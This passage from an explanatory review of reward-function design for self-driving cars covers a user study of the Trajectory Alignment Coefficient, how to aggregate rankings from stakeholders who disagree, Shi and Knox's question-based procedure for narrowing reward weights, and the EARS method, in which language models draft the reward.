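| With coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also leave out the work of producing the ranking. Three participants chose perfectly without the coefficient.

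However, the "domain expert's" ranking of the trajectories came from a count of steps without hunger, not from a person, and the researchers used the same count to decide which reward had trained better agents. The study shows that people find it hard to tell from a reward's numbers how it ranks behaviour, and that a score makes this much easier. It doesn't show how well the method works when the ranking comes from a passenger who is unsure, inattentive or inconsistent. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score can mislead if the preferences don't reflect what the person really thinks.

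### When people disagree

A self-driving car affects many people, and they may rank the same trips differently. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators, among others. Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work.

A designer can simply calculate a coefficient for each person and average them. Suppose nine passengers don't mind hard braking and a tenth gets carsick. Under reward A, the nine have a coefficient of 0.9 and the tenth has −0.6, for an average of 0.75. Under reward B, all ten have 0.7. A has the higher average, although it ranks rides mostly in reverse for the carsick passenger. A designer who also looks at the lowest coefficient would notice this and could ask how bad the rides are for that person.

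Combining the rankings first, by majority vote, can fail in another way. Suppose the car can drive fast, drive smoothly or give cyclists a wide berth:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a hurry | Fast | Smooth | Wide berth |
| Carsick passenger | Smooth | Wide berth | Fast |
| Cyclist | Wide berth | Fast | Smooth |

Two of the three rank fast above smooth, two rank smooth above a wide berth, and two rank a wide berth above fast. No reward can agree with all three majorities, because returns are numbers and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle. The coefficient also assumes that the human ranking has no cycles.

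Some disagreements don't need a compromise. When travelling alone, the carsick passenger can choose a comfort mode and the passenger in a hurry can choose a fast one. Knox and colleagues similarly suggest different rewards for different regions and users, or a single reward that takes the context into account. But the cyclist can't choose the mode of a passing car. Someone has to decide how much weight to give the cyclist, which a ranking by passengers can't determine.

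Knox and colleagues also propose expressing all outcomes in money, so that they can be added without separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. Comfort could also be priced by what people would pay for it. But as with the patients paid to exercise, money isn't worth the same to everyone, so using the amount each passenger would pay would give a poorer passenger's discomfort less weight.

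### Narrowing the weights by asking questions

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a three-step procedure that people without technical training could use to build a reward themselves, instead of judging a finished one.

The designer begins by listing everything the car should do and asking why each item matters, until the answer is something people want for its own sake. Avoiding traffic and roadworks saves time, while avoiding tolls and using less fuel saves money. Driving safely and smoothly serves two goals, fewer collisions and less discomfort for passengers. The designer then finds a measure for each goal, such as the length of the trip in seconds or a passenger's satisfaction score.

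This step helps separate ends from means, but the measurements still need care. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk as a measure for collisions. An emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also produces a high peak, so the reward would need another term to distinguish it from an impact. Where a car could exploit a single measure, they recommend using several, so that the car can do well on all of them only by coming close to the real goal.

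The next step removes unnecessary measurements. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and gives each measurement a cost. A measurement is "covered" if it is in the reward, or if it has direct causes in the graph and all of them are covered. An algorithm then finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer cares about. It does this by looking for the lowest-cost set of points that blocks every path from the original causes to the chosen outcomes.

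For example, suppose passenger satisfaction has two causes, jerk and late braking. Surveying satisfaction costs 10 units, recording jerk costs 1 and detecting late braking costs 3. The algorithm chooses jerk and late braking, for a total of 4. But if nobody thought to include late braking in the graph, the algorithm chooses jerk alone, for a total of 1. The car may then brake smoothly but late enough to frighten people. The algorithm finds the best answer only for the graph it is given, so someone who knows what frightens passengers should help draw the graph.

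Replacing satisfaction with its causes also conflicts somewhat with Knox and colleagues' advice to reward outcomes instead of ways to achieve them. Even when the graph contains every cause, the reward has to combine them correctly. Shi and Knox use a weighted sum, so a nonlinear term like the comfort mode's squared jerk has to be built into the measurement itself.

In the last step, people answer questions about invented trips, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. With only two terms, delay and hard braking, there is a single number to find, namely how many minutes of delay are as bad as one hard braking. Suppose the designer starts with a range of 0 to 8 minutes, and the passenger's true answer is 2.2:

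| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Would you accept 4 more minutes to avoid one hard braking? | No | 0 to 4 |
| Would you accept 2? | Yes | 2 to 4 |
| Would you accept 3? | No | 2 to 3 |

Ten questions narrow the range to about half a second. With more terms, the possible weights form a region with many dimensions, and each question cuts that region near its centre. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. The designer can also round the figures in the invented trips to make them easier to compare.

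These questions, like the one about the office robot's delay in the first section, are easier to answer than a question about weights, but people can still get them wrong. A passenger may imagine hard braking as worse than it is, or forget how annoying a delay becomes on a daily commute. Letting people experience both the braking and the delay before they answer would help.

The procedure treats every answer as certain, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true value. If the passenger mistakenly says yes to the first question, the range becomes 4 to 8 and can never again include 2.2. The passenger then says no to 6, 5 and 4.5, and the estimate ends up near 4. Each new question concerns only weights that are still possible, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a contradiction can't reveal the mistake. To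 detect one, a designer could repeat an early question or watch for a long run of identical answers, which suggests that the true value lies outside the range. The method for robots in crowds that learned from comparisons tolerated mistakes better, because it allowed for some chance of an unexpected answer to each question.

The same feature can hide disagreement between people. Suppose one passenger would accept a delay of half a minute to avoid a hard braking, a carsick passenger would accept 6.5 minutes, and the designer alternates questions between them. After four questions, the range is 2.5 to 3 minutes if the passenger in a hurry answers first, and 5 to 5.5 minutes if the carsick passenger does. Neither range fits either passenger, and the procedure doesn't show that they disagreed. It would be better to question each person separately and then decide openly what to do about the difference.

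Shi and Knox prove that their selection algorithm finds the minimum-cost set. Their limit on the number of questions comes from earlier mathematical work. They report no experiments and no stakeholders took part, so we don't know whether people without technical training could list the goals, agree on a causal graph or answer the questions reliably.

### Letting language models draft the reward

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces a method that automates much of this work, called Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). It is "experience-free" because it produces a reward without running a real or simulated car. This matters because methods that learn from comparisons usually need recordings of bad behaviour as well as good, and recording bad driving on real roads is dangerous.

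EARS starts with a conversation between two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. The conversation follows a fixed sequence of prompts. The models list what people might want, discard anything they can't measure with the available data, and write a short program to calculate each remaining term. They also guess the lowest and highest total each term could reach over a trip.

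The method then invents trips by picking random totals within those ranges. It pairs trips that differ in at most two terms, so they are easier to compare, and looks for the pair whose order is most uncertain given the answers so far. EARS then gets a judgment of which trip is better, from a person or another source, and updates the weights. One version treats the answers as exact, as Shi and Knox do, while another allows for random errors.

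Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and self-driving cars on a highway. For each task, they treated two existing rewards as the truth and measured how well EARS could recover them, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient calculated on 500 simulated trajectories. They compared EARS with simply asking the language model to write a reward.

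In one set of tests, another language model answered the comparison questions, using a written description of the goals like one that a careful person might produce. EARS usually did better than the direct request. For one of the insulin rewards, its coefficient was 0.85, compared with 0.27. The highway results were less encouraging:

| True highway reward | Direct request | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
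| Speed, safe gaps and gentle acceleration | 0.27 | About 0 |

Both methods could recover a reward with a single goal. When the reward also valued safe gaps and gentle acceleration, neither did well. EARS ranked trips little better than chance, and with a much more detailed description it reached only 0.20. This test is the closest to a trade-off between task and discomfort.

That reward isn't a good standard for driving, either. It comes from an earlier benchmark and gives 0 points on a step with a collision. It also gives 0 points on every step when all vehicles on the highway stand still, while a car that drives well and then crashes keeps the points it earned before the crash. The reward therefore fails the crash comparison by scoring the crash above standing still. With a coefficient of 1, EARS would have reproduced this fault.

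Other tests computed the answers from the true reward, and in these EARS matched or beat methods that learned from simulated trips. It used 1,000 exact answers or 2,000 with random errors. At 10 seconds per question, a person would need more than five and a half hours to answer 2,000, so a version of EARS that relied on people would have to work with far fewer answers.

The conversation between the models helped. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped it and invented trips directly from the simulator's raw data, the coefficient fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other. The method wasted questions on the many quantities in the raw data that were unrelated to any goal.

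No real stakeholders took part in any of these tests. A language model played the stakeholder in the conversation, and either a formula or a language model answered the questions. A model can list many things that passengers commonly want, but it has no experience of carsickness, and a need that few people have written about may never come up. If the conversation omits late braking, for example, questions about the other terms will not add it. Having a few passengers, cyclists and pedestrians review the list before the questions begin would be an easy safeguard.

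Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ask whether people can make sense of invented trips, since some combine totals that could never occur together. A passenger might have to compare two trips with very high speeds, tiny gaps and no braking. To find out, researchers could have people take several rides in a simulator and rank them, then later rank the same rides from the numbers alone. If the two rankings differ, the answers about invented trips are poor evidence of how those trips would feel.
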